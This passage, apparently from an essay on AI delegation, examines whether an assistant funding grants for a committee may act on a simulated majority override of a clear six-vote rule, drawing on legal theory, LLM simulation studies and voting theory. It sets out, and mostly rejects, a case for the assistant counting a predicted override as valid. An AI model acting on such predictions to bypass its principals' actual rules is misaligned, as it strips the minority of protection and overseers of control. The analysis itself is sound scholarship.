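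This is a good record, but an appeal in a divided committee is harder to predict. The Federal Open Market Committee usually decides by a wide margin, so a simulation can get the rate right while getting several members' votes wrong. The outcomes may also be in the models' training data, as with past Senate votes.

Simulations of legislatures have focused on debates and ordinary votes. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) put agents modelled on senators into a structured debate of the Intelligence Committee. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) simulated a legislature to predict roll-call votes, and *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) applied a similar idea. Roll-call forecasts start from questions that have already reached a vote, so they don't cover procedural disputes over whether to hold a vote at all.

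In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) came closer to simulating whole meetings. They trained models on transcripts from an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. People often had trouble telling the simulated excerpts from real ones. The researchers also scored whether the simulated meetings covered the agenda, kept to its order and attempted votes. For attempting votes, untrained models scored between 0.09 and 0.17 out of 1 and trained models between 0.30 and 0.55, so even the trained models often failed to reach the vote on which a committee's decision depends.

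The paper's set-up is poorly suited to points of order, despite its title. The agents speak in a fixed rotation, so a member cannot interrupt when a breach occurs. Each agent is also given only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, well under a thousand words, so a ruling from the first half-hour would be gone by the time a member tried to cite it as a precedent.

### Do simulated members deliberate like people?

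Groups of models can sound like people while reaching their decisions differently. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a benchmark study, ran 1,980 deliberations among five agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models' discussions scored almost the same for quality as those of human groups (2.94 against 2.98 on a four-point scale), but the models' views were closer together, with an average distance between members of 6.5, compared with 18.8 for people.

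According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), people's views moved closer together during discussion, from 18.8 to 17.6, while the models' views moved slightly apart, from 6.5 to between 6.8 and 6.9. A related conference paper by Flechtner (2026) is titled *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch*, but "procedural" refers to how well members discuss a question, not to motions, rulings or thresholds.

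*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu et al., 2026) compared human and model groups on a logic puzzle. The model groups followed the majority more often, shared less of the information that only one member had, and settled on an answer sooner. A lone member with the right answer persuaded the others mainly by repeating it early. If models behave the same way in procedural votes, a simulated Manchin or Sinema would be too likely to join the other 48 Democrats. But a logic puzzle has a correct answer and no party leaders, so the size of this error in simulations of real committees is unknown.

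People often change their minds, or refuse to, for reasons that never come up in the discussion. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a system that adjusts an agent's opinion according to the strength of the arguments it hears. They tested it on 2,495 records of people's opinions before and after real discussions. It worked best for people who moved in the direction of the arguments they had heard. Across everyone, the improvement was modest, because many people kept their view or changed it for some other reason. Such a system would have trouble modelling a member who upholds a ruling because she expects to be in the minority next year, unless she gave that reason in the discussion.

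### No simulated appeals

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no language-model simulation in which a member appeals a chair's ruling, a majority overrides a clear threshold, or members disagree about which rulebook applies. The searches were not exhaustive, and an unpublished system may do some of this. Emergence World comes closest, because its agents could have proposed changing the 70 per cent rule.

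The experiments therefore leave open whether simulated members can separate wanting a grant from believing the rule allows it. The Senate votes of January 2022 would be a simple test, since Manchin and Sinema supported the bill but not the rule change. A simulation in which software enforces the threshold cannot reproduce that choice, because its members never vote on the threshold.

Research on software agents offers one of the missing parts, a distinction between having the power to do something and being permitted to do it. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010), which predates language models, describes a chair who has the power to give the floor to the best candidate whenever it is free, but is not permitted to do so if that member has had the last three turns. A chair who does it anyway incurs a penalty, but the member still gets to speak. If a simulation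 made the same distinction, the majority in version B could overturn a correct ruling and get its grant, while the other members continued to treat the decision as a breach of the rule.

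## Does a rule change that the simulation predicts count as the committee's decision?

An assistant can try to predict what the members would do, or what the committee would validly decide under its rules. The two predictions are usually the same. In version A, if five members vote that "advocacy" does not cover litigation, they are properly using the committee's power to settle an unclear rule, so the predictions match. In version B the predictions can differ, because five members might override a threshold that clearly requires six votes.

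The two answers differ only if the override is likely. With four willing supporters and one reluctant one, the override had an estimated 26 per cent chance, so an assistant acting on the most likely outcome would refuse the grant either way. If the five supporters act together and have a 60 per cent chance of carrying out the override, the most likely outcome is a grant that the rules forbid, and the assistant has to choose which answer to act on.

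### The case for counting the override

The argument for acting on the predicted override runs as follows:

1. The assistant should fill a gap in its instructions as the committee would.
2. The committee can act only through its procedures, because nine opinions do not make a decision until something combines them.
3. Those procedures let five members reverse a ruling by the chair.
4. Five members would use this power to fund the litigation group.
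5. An assistant that leaves the power out of its simulation replaces the committee's procedure with one of its own.

If all five steps hold, the grant counts as the committee's decision.

The first two steps apply Elhauge's reasoning about legislatures to a committee. An assistant that accepted every obstacle in the committee's procedure but ignored the ways around them would be selective. Elhauge also points out that until the legislature acts, a statute means whatever the courts say it means. Similarly, if the assistant refuses, it is also making a decision, which may be final for an applicant with a deadline.

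The third step is the weakest. Five votes can reverse a ruling, but the argument works only if they can reverse even a plainly correct one. Under *Robert's Rules*, the chair can refuse to put an appeal against such a ruling to a vote, so the committee may not have this power. The Senate does have it, because its precedents prevail over its written rules. A committee could also acquire it if members had overridden clear rules before and everyone had accepted the results.

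The supporters can find some help in constitutional law. *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002) cites a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court said that a procedural requirement enacted by one legislature does not bind the next. But this principle, like the constitutional option, does not help if the same nine people adopted the six-vote rule.

### The case against

The committee's rules determine who belongs to it, how it meets and how many votes make a decision. Without them, the nine people would not form a body that could have instructed the assistant. In Minnesota, 67 legislators elected a Speaker, but the court held that they were too few to act as the House. Similarly, five members of the grants committee who ignore the threshold are arguably acting as individuals. For a similar reason, Easterbrook (2010) sides with the legislature that passed a law.

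Even if a real override would take effect anyway, a predicted one doesn't have the same force. Hart's scorer can be wrong and still have the last word, but that is because the scorer actually made the decision. In a simulation, nobody with authority has decided anything. The votes in version A are also imaginary, but the assistant needs them only to work out how to use authority the committee has really given it, whereas in version B it would need them to create authority that the rules withhold.

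The minority may also have relied on the rule. Suppose one of the four opponents voted to let the assistant award grants between meetings because she knew that litigation groups needed six votes. She gave up the chance to argue against each grant in person and expected the threshold to protect her instead. If the assistant counts a predicted override, she loses that protection as well. This argument is weaker in version A, where the text never made clear what she could rely on, and in a body where overrides are common. After September 2025, for example, no senator could safely assume that the written threshold would apply to the next group of nominees.

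A real override happens in front of the people it harms. The minutes record who voted for it, and opponents can respond, complain to the foundation's board or propose a compromise, as senators did in September 2025. When an override is only simulated, no member has voted to set the rule aside or had to face the board. A defender of played-out rules could say that a good simulation already includes the reactions of opponents and the board, since a member who fears the board's response is less likely to vote for the override, but that only makes the prediction more accurate.

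The assistant would also have to decide whether the simulated override sets a precedent, and neither choice matches what would follow a real override. In a real committee, the supporters take a risk by overriding the rule, because another five members can use the same method against them next time. If the assistant treats its own simulation as a precedent, it has changed the committee's rules without a vote. If it doesn't, the supporters get their grant and can still use the six-vote rule to block advocacy they dislike.

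### Does a hypothetical agreement bind anyone?

A well-known objection in political philosophy to hypothetical agreements bears on this dispute. John Rawls argued that principles of justice are the ones people would agree on if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

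Dworkin imagines poker players who find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player refuses to abandon the hand because he knows he is going to win. The others may tell him that he would have agreed to abandon it if someone had raised the question before the game. Dworkin thinks this adds nothing to their real argument, which is that abandoning the hand is fair. If the player can answer that argument, he does not also have to explain why an agreement he never made doesn't bind him. By the same reasoning, the four opponents in version B are not bound by a vote that was never held, even though they would have lost it.

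The assistant's defender can answer that the committee has actually instructed the assistant, and that the assistant uses the hypothetical vote as evidence of what the committee wants, without claiming that the vote creates an obligation. Dworkin allows for this use. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would consent to a transfusion, because that shows what he was inclined to want at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted.

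This reply works well for ordinary gaps and for version A, but less well for version B. The patient has one will, while the committee has nine members who disagree. A preference shared by five of them becomes the committee's preference only through a procedure, and in version B the members disagree about whether the procedure allows that.

Each simulated step also takes the members further from the circumstances in which the assistant has to act. Dworkin gives the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday and learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. What he would have accepted on Monday doesn't justify making him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A simulation has the opposite problem, since it treats what members might accept after hours of argument, a ruling and an appeal as what they accept today.

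The reasons for a predicted vote matter too. Dworkin considers a player who would have accepted a rule he disliked rather than miss the game, and who is lucky that nobody insisted on it. If the fifth supporter in version B would vote for the override only because the other four kept pressing her, her predicted vote is good evidence of how the meeting would end, but it doesn't show much about whether she wants to set the rule aside.

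### Can a group of people have an intention?

Treating the simulation as evidence of the committee's intention requires assuming that a committee can have one. Judges make a similar assumption when they ask what a legislature would have wanted. In *United States v. Klinger* (1952), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit had to decide whether prosecutors had charged a fraud involving sugar rationing too late. The normal time limit was three years, but a wartime law suspended "the running" of such limits until three years after hostilities ended. Hostilities ended at the end of 1946, so, read literally, the law meant that the three-year limit started only in 1950 and the indictment of March 1950 was in time.

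Hand could not believe that Congress wanted to give prosecutors twice as long for wartime crimes as for later ones. He decided that the law had suspended only the bar on prosecution, which therefore took effect at the end of 1949, and the defendants went free. Judges, he wrote, have to work out how the people who wrote a text "would have dealt with the concrete occasion". He added that those who feel certain of the answer are the least suited to look for it. *Statutory Interpretation* (Posner, 1983) calls this approach imaginative reconstruction.

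Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Its members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and most may never have thought about the question that later reaches a court. According to *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015), many schools of legal thought that otherwise disagree accept that Congress has no actual intention on the hard questions. Learned Hand had accepted this too, writing that there is usually no answer to what Congress intended, if that means what anybody had in mind.

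Shepsle's objection therefore has little force against a judge or an assistant who admits to constructing an answer, but more against the claim that version B has a single intention to be found. Five members want to fund the group and four don't, while all nine may have wanted the six-vote rule when they adopted it. The assistant cannot satisfy both the wish for the grant and the wish for the rule.

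Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, suggests asking about decisions instead of intentions. The US Supreme Court can decide a case even when its nine justices have different reasons, and nobody looks for an intention they all share. In a legislature, rules mark when debate has closed and the members have decided something. Nourse therefore wants judges to read the record of debates in light of Congress's own rules. They should start with the latest decision about the relevant text, prefer statements that are close to that decision and specific to the question, and never treat the losing side's speeches as a guide to the text's meaning.

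An assistant can read a committee's minutes in the same way. In version B, it should look for the decision that added the words "including litigation". A speech by a member who opposed those words is weak evidence of what they mean, even if she now belongs to the majority. Nourse's method doesn't support counting a predicted override as a decision, because it works backwards from decisions the members have made. She also doesn't want judges to police Congress's procedure. Her principles are for resolving unclear texts, and she thinks courts have no competence to strike down a law because Congress broke its own rules in passing it.

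### Where Elhauge stops predicting

Elhauge goes further than Nourse by letting judges estimate what a legislature would do on a question it has never decided. He also lets them follow the present legislature instead of the one that passed the statute, and argues that the earlier legislature would agree to this. For example, the legislature of 2000 could choose to control how courts fill gaps in its own statutes in 2100, or how they fill gaps in every older statute while it is in office. Elhauge thinks it would prefer the second, because people care more about the laws they live under. Committee members might accept a similar bargain, in which each generation settles the unclear rules it inherits.

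The bargain covers only unclear rules. If a statute's meaning is clear, Elhauge wants judges to follow it even when they believe the present legislature would change it. That belief needs to be tested by putting the change through the legislative process. A judge who acts on the belief alone lets the present legislature undo an earlier decision through an easier process than the one used to make it.

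This directly answers the fifth step of the argument for counting the override. An assistant that acts on the prediction also replaces the committee's procedure, because it lets the majority skip the meeting where they would have to carry out the override. Elhauge uses enactable preferences to fill gaps, and the words "including litigation" leave no gap about the threshold. His definition of those preferences therefore doesn't help the majority in version B, although it might seem to because five members could get their way.

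He adds two more conditions, that judges should not favour one side when each can block the other, and that they should follow a change in the legislature's preferences only when some official action has recorded it. Without such a record, he argues, they will make honest mistakes or pass off their own views as the legislature's. An assistant that applied this second condition strictly could never act on a change of mind it had only predicted. That seems too strict for a small committee whose members' views are easy to find out, but it is reasonable when the change would take a protection away from the minority.

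Elhauge also shows that the likeliest decision is not always the best one to act on. Suppose the assistant gives a 40 per cent chance to no grant, 15 per cent to a grant of $50,000 and 45 per cent to one of $100,000. If the members' dissatisfaction is proportional to the difference between the amount granted and the amount they would have chosen, the $50,000 grant is best, although it is the least likely.

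| The assistant awards | Average difference from the committee's decision |
|---|---|
| nothing | $52,500 |
| $50,000 | $42,500 |
| $100,000 | $47,500 |

Elhauge proves that the same holds for any three options on a line when none has a chance above 50 per cent. The result is useful when members disagree about an amount. But it does not yield a compromise in version B, because a $50,000 grant to a litigation group needs six votes, just as a $100,000 grant does.

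These limits also restrict the assistant's own judgment. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and says that when earlier cases support several answers equally well, a judge chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy. Elhauge would have judges put off that choice for as long as they can predict better than chance what the legislature would enact. This is a sensible restriction for an assistant with its own views about suing polluters.

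### A starting procedure that may replace itself

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a method called coherent extrapolated volition, under which a predicted change of procedure counts. He meant it as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. If the people in this prediction would prefer another way of working out what they want, the AI should adopt that instead. Yudkowsky therefore called the starting procedure an "initial dynamic".

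On this model, the six-vote rule would have no special standing once the simulation began. But the people in Yudkowsky's prediction are wiser than real people, while the members in a simulation with played-out rules are meant to be as impatient and partisan as the real ones. A member who would override the rule for the sake of this grant might, on reflection, prefer a committee that kept to it. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require far more agreement before taking a specific positive step than before heeding an objection, and a five-to-four vote to remove a safeguard would show little agreement.

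The starting procedure can also affect the result when the members are free to replace it. In Barbera and Jackson's model, the grants committee would keep whichever threshold it started with, so whoever chooses the starting rule also chooses the final one. Yudkowsky's AI would have to start from a procedure its programmers picked. The committee already has a procedure its members adopted, which is a reason to give that procedure more weight than the programmers' choice.

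### Telling interpretation from defiance

The group would get funding in version A under both positions, but the positions differ on version B, so an assistant that counts only valid decisions has to tell the two versions apart. It can't do so just by measuring how far a reading departs from the literal text. In *Klinger*, Hand conceded that "running" had its literal meaning in the 1942 law that the wartime law amended, but he still gave it another meaning in the amendment.

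A simulation can test members' motives in a way that a real meeting cannot. The assistant could replace the group that sues polluters with one that sues to stop wind farms, leave the rule as it is, and see whether each member still reads "advocacy" the same way. A member who reads the word differently for the two groups is voting for the result she wants.

But the validity of a vote does not depend on the voters' motives. In version A, a supporter may choose the narrow reading of "advocacy" only because she wants the grant to pass, and her vote still counts because the rules let a majority choose between two reasonable readings. In version B, all five supporters might have an old copy of the rules without the words "including litigation". They would vote in good faith, but the grant would still be one vote short.

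The better question is whether a member with no stake in the result could accept the reading. In version A, someone who opposed the grant could honestly think that litigation is not advocacy, but in version B she would have to think that "advocacy, including litigation" excludes litigation. Hand could defend his reading with a Senate report and the odd results of the alternative, neither of which depended on who he hoped would win. The supporters in version B would need evidence of that kind. They might have some if, for instance, the group had only once joined a lawsuit someone else brought, or if the minutes showed that the committee added the words to deal with disputed elections.

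Some cases fall in between. Suppose the rule does not define "advocacy", as in version A, but chairs have ruled three times that the term covers litigation and nobody appealed. Five members could validly reverse a fourth such ruling, because the text does not settle the question and a majority may depart from its own precedents. But the three earlier rulings gave the minority good reason to rely on the old reading. Elhauge would keep an established interpretation until an official act showed that preferences had changed, so his test is stricter here than the committee's own rules.

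When the assistant cannot tell which kind of case it has, it can consider who could correct a mistake. In a companion article, Elhauge argues that judges who cannot estimate a legislature's preferences should sometimes choose the reading more likely to make the legislature respond. In the grants committee, that means refusing the grant, because the five supporters have the votes to settle an unclear rule at the next meeting and the four opponents do not. The method works only if the harm from waiting is acceptable, and here the applicant would miss its deadline. But if the assistant pays the grant and the members later decide that six votes were necessary, they may be unable to get the money back.

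## How should the simulation proceed when its rules are disputed or rewritten?

An assistant simulating a procedural dispute has to track the rules as well as the members' opinions, because a ruling or vote during the meeting can change how many votes the next motion needs. It also has to decide which rule changes to allow, what to do when branches of the simulation end differently, and when to stop.

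### What the simulator keeps track of

The simulator's state is everything that affects what can happen next. For the grants committee, this includes the motion and any procedural question that members must settle before they return to it. It also includes the rulebook, the precedents, the chair, the time left, and each member's position on the grant and on the procedure.

*Formalizing Robert's Rules of Order* (Prakken, 1997) describes meetings in much this way. Procedural acts change the state of the meeting, and the planned software would determine whether an act breaks the rules, how it changes the state, and how a member could get a particular procedural result. Most of the state stays the same from one act to the next, so the program would keep a record of the meeting, update it when something changes, and look up values as needed. Prakken left open how the system should let people violate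 the procedure, or set it aside when they need to. A simulator needs a way to handle both before it can play out version B.

*Software support for face-to-face parliamentary procedure* (Dahlstrom and Shanks, 2006) describes a program that shows people in a real meeting the pending items and the actions the rules allow. A simulator can choose its next step from a similar list, but the list must also include some actions the rules forbid, since real members sometimes take them and nobody objects.

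The table follows one branch of version C, in which the chair applies the committee's own rule and five members reverse the ruling.

| Event | Question now pending | Votes the grant needs | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter moves the grant | the grant | five or six (disputed) | adds the motion |
| An opponent raises a point of order | the point of order | five or six (disputed) | adds the objection |
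| The chair rules that the committee's rule governs | the grant | six | adds the ruling as a precedent |
| A supporter appeals and another seconds | whether the ruling stands | six | adds the appeal |
| Five members vote to reverse the ruling | the grant | five | replaces the ruling with the committee's vote |
| Five members vote for the grant | none | – | adds the grant |

The text of both documents stays the same. The simulator should store precedents separately from that text, because five members can reverse this precedent at a later meeting, but amending the six-vote rule takes six.

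The rulebook also has to contain the procedure for appeals, which varies. An advisory committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, votes on an appeal immediately and can overrule its chair by a majority of the members present and voting. The University of Wisconsin–Parkside's *Simplified Rules of Procedure*, for students who simulate the Organization of American States, list a two-thirds vote instead. Two-thirds of nine is six, so under that rule the branch in the table would end with the appeal.

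When a step could go more than one way, the simulator copies the state and continues each copy as a separate branch with its own probability.

### Six policies

The assistant can handle disputed or changing rules in at least six ways:

- Frozen rules: the simulated members cannot change any rule.
- Played-out rules: the simulated members may change or override the rules, and the assistant follows one run to its end.
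- Formal amendment only: members may change a rule, but only by the procedure that the rulebook sets for amending it.
- Weighted branches: the assistant plays out the rules in every branch and adds up the probabilities of the branches that reach each outcome.
- Common ground: the assistant acts only on what holds in every credible branch.
- Asking: the assistant stops the simulation and puts the question to the committee.

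Some of these approaches have published precedents. Most simulations with language models keep the voting rule fixed, while Yudkowsky's proposal lets the starting procedure replace itself. Elhauge thinks courts should sometimes prompt a legislature to decide. Weighted branches and common ground adapt two standard ideas in decision theory, maximising the average result and guarding against the worst one, to the grants example.

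The closest model for formal amendment is *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, which separates a protocol's core rules from those that software agents may change while it runs. In its example, the agents share a resource, and a chair picks who uses it next. The agents can change how the chair picks, how many turns in a row one user may have, and what the user may do with the resource. These rules have four, three and two options respectively, giving 24 possible sets of rules.

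An agent with the power to propose a change needs another agent to second it. If nobody objects, the change takes effect. Otherwise, the agents argue and vote. They can also vote at a higher level on how much support the first vote should require, such as a simple majority or two-thirds. Nobody can change the rules of the top level. The designers can block inconsistent combinations of rules, and can restrict changes that move too far from the present rules or make the system work worse.

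### Version C in numbers

In version C, suppose the assistant estimates a 30 per cent chance that the chair and the members would accept that the foundation's bylaws govern, in which case five votes would be enough. Otherwise the chair requires six votes, a supporter appeals, and the result depends on the fifth supporter, who has a 40 per cent chance of voting to reverse the chair's ruling.

| Branch | Probability | Is the litigation group eligible? |
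|---|---|---|
| The bylaws govern | 0.30 | yes |
| The chair requires six votes, and five members reverse the ruling | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | yes |
| The chair requires six votes, and the ruling stands | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | no |

The group is eligible with probability 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58, but the most likely single branch makes it ineligible. A simulator that takes the most likely step each time will follow that branch and be wrong more often than right.

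A court with several judges can face a related problem. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) explain that it can vote on each issue and combine the results into a judgment, or vote on the outcome directly, and that the votes on the issues may imply a different outcome from the direct vote. Suppose the grants committee has to decide whether its own rule governs and whether this group litigates. The six-vote threshold applies only if both answers are yes. Three members say yes to both, three say yes only to the first, and three say yes only to the second. Each question gets six yeses out of nine, so the threshold applies if the chair puts them separately. If the chair asks directly whether the threshold applies, only three members say yes. A simulator therefore also has to predict how the chair would frame the vote.

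The next table shows how the policies respond as the two estimates change. The assistant treats any branch with a probability of at least 5 per cent as credible. Under played-out rules, it takes the most likely step each time.

| Chance that the bylaws govern | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fifth supporter votes to reverse | 40% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Frozen rules | refuse | refuse | refuse | fund |
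| Played-out rules | refuse | refuse | fund | fund |
| Formal amendment only | refuse | refuse | refuse | fund |
| Weighted branches | fund (0.58) | refuse (0.44) | fund (0.86) | fund (0.76) |
| Common ground | no decision | no decision | no decision | no decision |
| Asking | ask | ask | ask | ask |

If p is the chance that the bylaws govern and q is the chance that the fifth supporter votes to reverse, the probability of eligibility is p + (1 − p)q. When p is 30 per cent, this probability exceeds one half if q is above about 29 per cent. The two estimates of q, 40 and 20 per cent, fall on either side of that threshold and differ because of a single override in the fifth supporter's record, so one old vote can determine whether the applicant is funded.

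The calculation also omits appeals against a ruling in favour of the bylaws, though it includes appeals against a ruling in favour of the committee's rule. The four opponents would probably appeal a ruling for the bylaws too, and the fifth supporter might join them if she considers the six-vote rule binding. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she joins them, the probability of eligibility falls to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.28 = 0.49.

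### Where each policy works and where it fails

Freezing the rules suits a committee with a clear rule that protects a minority, especially if its members have always followed it. It fails in a body where precedents override the text. After September 2025, for example, an assistant that froze the Senate's Rule XXII as written would have been wrong about how many votes it takes to end debate on grouped nominees. Freezing the rules also doesn't settle which of two conflicting documents applies. In version C, the assistant can only pick the document that more probably governs, and the simulation then doesn't show the 30 per cent chance that it picked the wrong one.

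In the table, allowing formal amendments gives the same answers as frozen rules because only five members want to lower the threshold and an amendment takes six. The two policies would differ if one of the opponents disliked this grant but thought the threshold was a bad rule. If she had a 25 per cent chance of voting with the five supporters to amend it, the probability of eligibility would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 48 per cent. Allowing formal amendments works best where members actually use the amendment procedure. However, an amendment that needs notice at an earlier meeting may come too late for the applicant, and the policy leaves out every change that members make by precedent.

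Letting the simulated members play out a dispute over the rules works best for a body whose real members have openly overridden rules and left a record of each member's vote. A single run is a poor guide to a close dispute because small changes in wording can alter what the simulated members do. Repeated runs help, but the assistant needs many of them. If the true probability of an outcome is 58 per cent, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 58 reliably from 50. Using 1,000 runs reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points.

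Weighting the branches makes the fullest use of what the assistant knows, and it works well for many small decisions whose errors can cancel out. But 0.58 looks more precise than the guesses behind it. Even with a probability above one half, the assistant should refuse a grant if wrongly paying it is more than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly refusing it (0.58 / 0.42). And if the assistant counts only decisions that are valid under the governing document, it may have to leave out the branch in which five members reverse a correct ruling, which reduces the probability from 0.58 to 0.30.

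The assistant cannot decide the litigation grant by acting only on what all the credible branches agree on. The committee wants the best climate proposals funded in every branch, though, so the assistant can still approve the ordinary ones, check the litigation group's accounts, and set aside money for its grant. This policy becomes paralysing if the assistant counts far-fetched branches as credible, because any one of them can block an action. It also needs a default for when the branches disagree, because doing nothing until the deadline has the same effect on the applicant as a refusal.

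Asking works best when the question is short, the answer will arrive in time, and a mistake would be hard to correct. An assistant that asked about every dispute would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The answer may depend on whom the assistant asks and how it words the question. The chair's reply is only the chair's reading, and members may respond differently to "Which document governs?" and "May I fund this group?"

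### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

An assistant that is unsure which policy to follow needs a rule for choosing one, and may be unsure about that rule too. The committee has the same problem with its two documents, because it needs a voting rule to vote on which one governs.

Philosophers face this regress when they ask what someone should do if she doesn't know which principle to follow. One theorem shows that she can reach a definite answer without being certain at any level. Suppose funding the group has a value of 1 if the committee would have funded it and 0 otherwise, while asking has a guaranteed value of 0.45 after subtracting the loss from delay. The assistant gives equal credence to an averaging rule, which values an option at its average result, and a cautious rule, which values it at the midpoint between its average and worst results.

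Funding is worth 0.58 under the averaging rule and 0.29 under the cautious rule. Since the assistant doesn't know which figure to use, it applies both rules to the pair of figures, then to the resulting pair, and so on.

| Level | Value of funding by the averaging rule | Value of funding by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.363 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.381 |
| Limit | 0.387 | 0.387 |

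Asking is worth 0.45, so the two rules disagree at the first level. From the second level onwards both of them favour asking.

The theorem requires a finite number of rules, each of which gives every option a value and responds smoothly to small changes in the values it starts from. The values must share a common scale, and the same rule must be correct at every level. When the rules disagree about an option, its overall value must lie strictly between the highest and lowest values they give it. A second version of the theorem drops the smoothness and same-rule requirements, but it may need infinitely many levels and then more levels above those.

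A rule that depends only on the worst result violates the last condition. If the assistant gives such a rule even 1 per cent credence at every level, the value of funding gradually falls to zero. Common ground is close to such a rule, because one bad branch is enough to rule out an action. If the assistant also gives some credence to a rule that depends only on the best result, the range never narrows.

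The theorem helps an assistant that is unsure how cautious to be, but it doesn't settle version C for the committee. It describes one uncertain mind. The nine members may each be certain and still disagree, and they have no common scale for comparing the two documents. Some philosophers respond to the regress by arguing that at least one norm must apply to everyone regardless of what they believe. Similarly, an organisation can have a rule that its members cannot vote on, like the fixed top level in the software protocol.

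Suzuki and Horita (2017), in *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules*, study the regress for groups. They ask whether people who disagree about voting rules might reach the same outcome whichever rule they use to choose the rule. Suppose 14 people choose among a, b and c. Ten of them rank the options a-b-c and four rank them b-c-a. The group is considering three rules:

- Plurality picks the option with the most first places.
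- The Borda count gives one point for a first place and half a point for a second.
- Anti-plurality picks the option with the fewest last places.

Plurality and Borda pick a, and anti-plurality picks b. The group then votes on the three rules, and each member prefers a rule that gives them a better outcome. Of the ten who like a best, four rank plurality first and six rank Borda first, and all ten rank anti-plurality last. The other four rank anti-plurality first, plurality second and Borda third. In this vote, plurality picks Borda, while Borda and anti-plurality pick plurality. Since plurality and Borda both pick a, the outcome is a whichever rule the group uses to choose a rule.

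This happens about 98 per cent of the time when a large group chooses among three options with these three rules, under two standard assumptions about how preferences vary. The rules give different outcomes in about 47 per cent of cases under one of those assumptions. In William Riker's reconstruction of voters' preferences in the US presidential election of 1860, the regress leads to Stephen Douglas, who lost to Abraham Lincoln.

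The process fails when the three rules pick three different options. Everyone then prefers the rule that picks their own favourite, so each rule picks itself, and the pattern repeats at every higher level. Suzuki and Horita found that using some other sets of rules, or adding a suitable fourth rule to the original three, avoids this deadlock in large groups.

This definition of convergence is generous because it requires only that some way of ranking the rules leads to agreement. Members who are indifferent between two rules may not rank them in the way that does so. The original three rules cannot converge on two different outcomes, however, under a further assumption about how members compare tied results. If each rule also has a designated member to break ties, a similar result holds for any odd number of voters from three upwards, so it could apply to nine people choosing among three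 applicants.

Version C is a deadlock. Its two rules give different results, and the five supporters prefer the majority rule while the four opponents prefer the six-vote rule. If the committee chooses between the rules by majority vote, the majority rule wins five to four. If the choice requires six votes, the committee keeps the six-vote rule because only five members want to replace it. A vote on how to hold that vote would split the same way. The same obstacle keeps a majority quota in place when members already know how they will vote.

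Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, avoids the regress by not choosing a procedure. Each member names the procedure they think is right, and the committee adopts the outcome that the most members' procedures would produce. Suppose four members name the six-vote rule, three name the bylaws' majority rule, and two name a decision by the chair alone, who favours the grant. No procedure has majority support, but majority rule and the chair would both approve the grant. Five of the nine members named one of those two procedures, so the committee approves it.

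Dietrich acknowledges that members can easily manipulate this method. A supporter of the grant who believes in the six-vote rule could claim to believe in the bylaws. A simulator can partly remedy this by estimating members' views of procedure from what they said before anyone knew about the grant. The method also considers only each member's favourite procedure, so it ignores which one they think is worst. Unless the committee has agreed to decide this way, the result may be fair but not a good prediction of how the committee would end the dispute.

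### When to stop

Koolyk, Lev and Rosenschein's *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules* shows that, under several common voting rules, voters who keep changing their votes strategically may never reach a point where nobody wants to change again. A simulation in which members can also change the rules therefore needs some way to stop.

One way to detect a loop is to look for repeated states. If the rules in force, the members' positions and the pending question are the same as at an earlier point, the simulation is in a loop. The simulator should compare only the parts of the state that affect the next step, because the full record includes a growing list of past votes and so never repeats.

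The assistant can often work out how likely a loop is to end in each way without simulating every round. In the version C loop, two supporters abstain and each vote on the chair's ruling points to the other document. Suppose each round has a 10 per cent chance that the abstainers give way to the chair, who would let the grant pass, and a 20 per cent chance that they successfully move to ask the foundation's board. Otherwise the loop continues. The chance that it ends with the grant is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one in three, and it otherwise ends with the board. The chance that the loop is still going after five rounds is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

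The assistant can also limit the number of rule changes, much as *Robert's Rules* prohibits an appeal within an appeal. The limit must be high enough for disputes that need several steps, such as the Senate's in September 2025, which took two reversals. If the simulation reaches the limit, the assistant should treat the question as unresolved rather than adopt whichever rule is then in force. In Barbera and Jackson's five-voter example, the quota alternates between 2 and 3, so the final quota would depend on whether the limit was odd or even.

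A low limit is easier to defend when the options lie on a line, as the possible sizes of a grant do. In *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024), members vote between pairs of options for a fixed number of rounds. Each member has a favourite point on the line and likes other options less the further they are from it. The probability that the members end up with the best option for the group as a whole approaches one after only a few rounds. This result doesn't apply to the question of which document governs, because there is no compromise between the two answers.

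The committee's timetable is the most natural limit. The method is meant to determine what the members would decide if they deliberated for longer, but a simulation with unlimited time would give a stubborn minority or a persistent majority chances that the real meeting would not. Suppose the committee has 45 minutes left and follows *Robert's Rules*, under which the chair may speak twice on an appeal and the other eight members once each. At two minutes per speech, an appeal takes 20 minutes, so there is time for two appeals. ICANN's advisory committee could fit in more, because it votes on appeals immediately.

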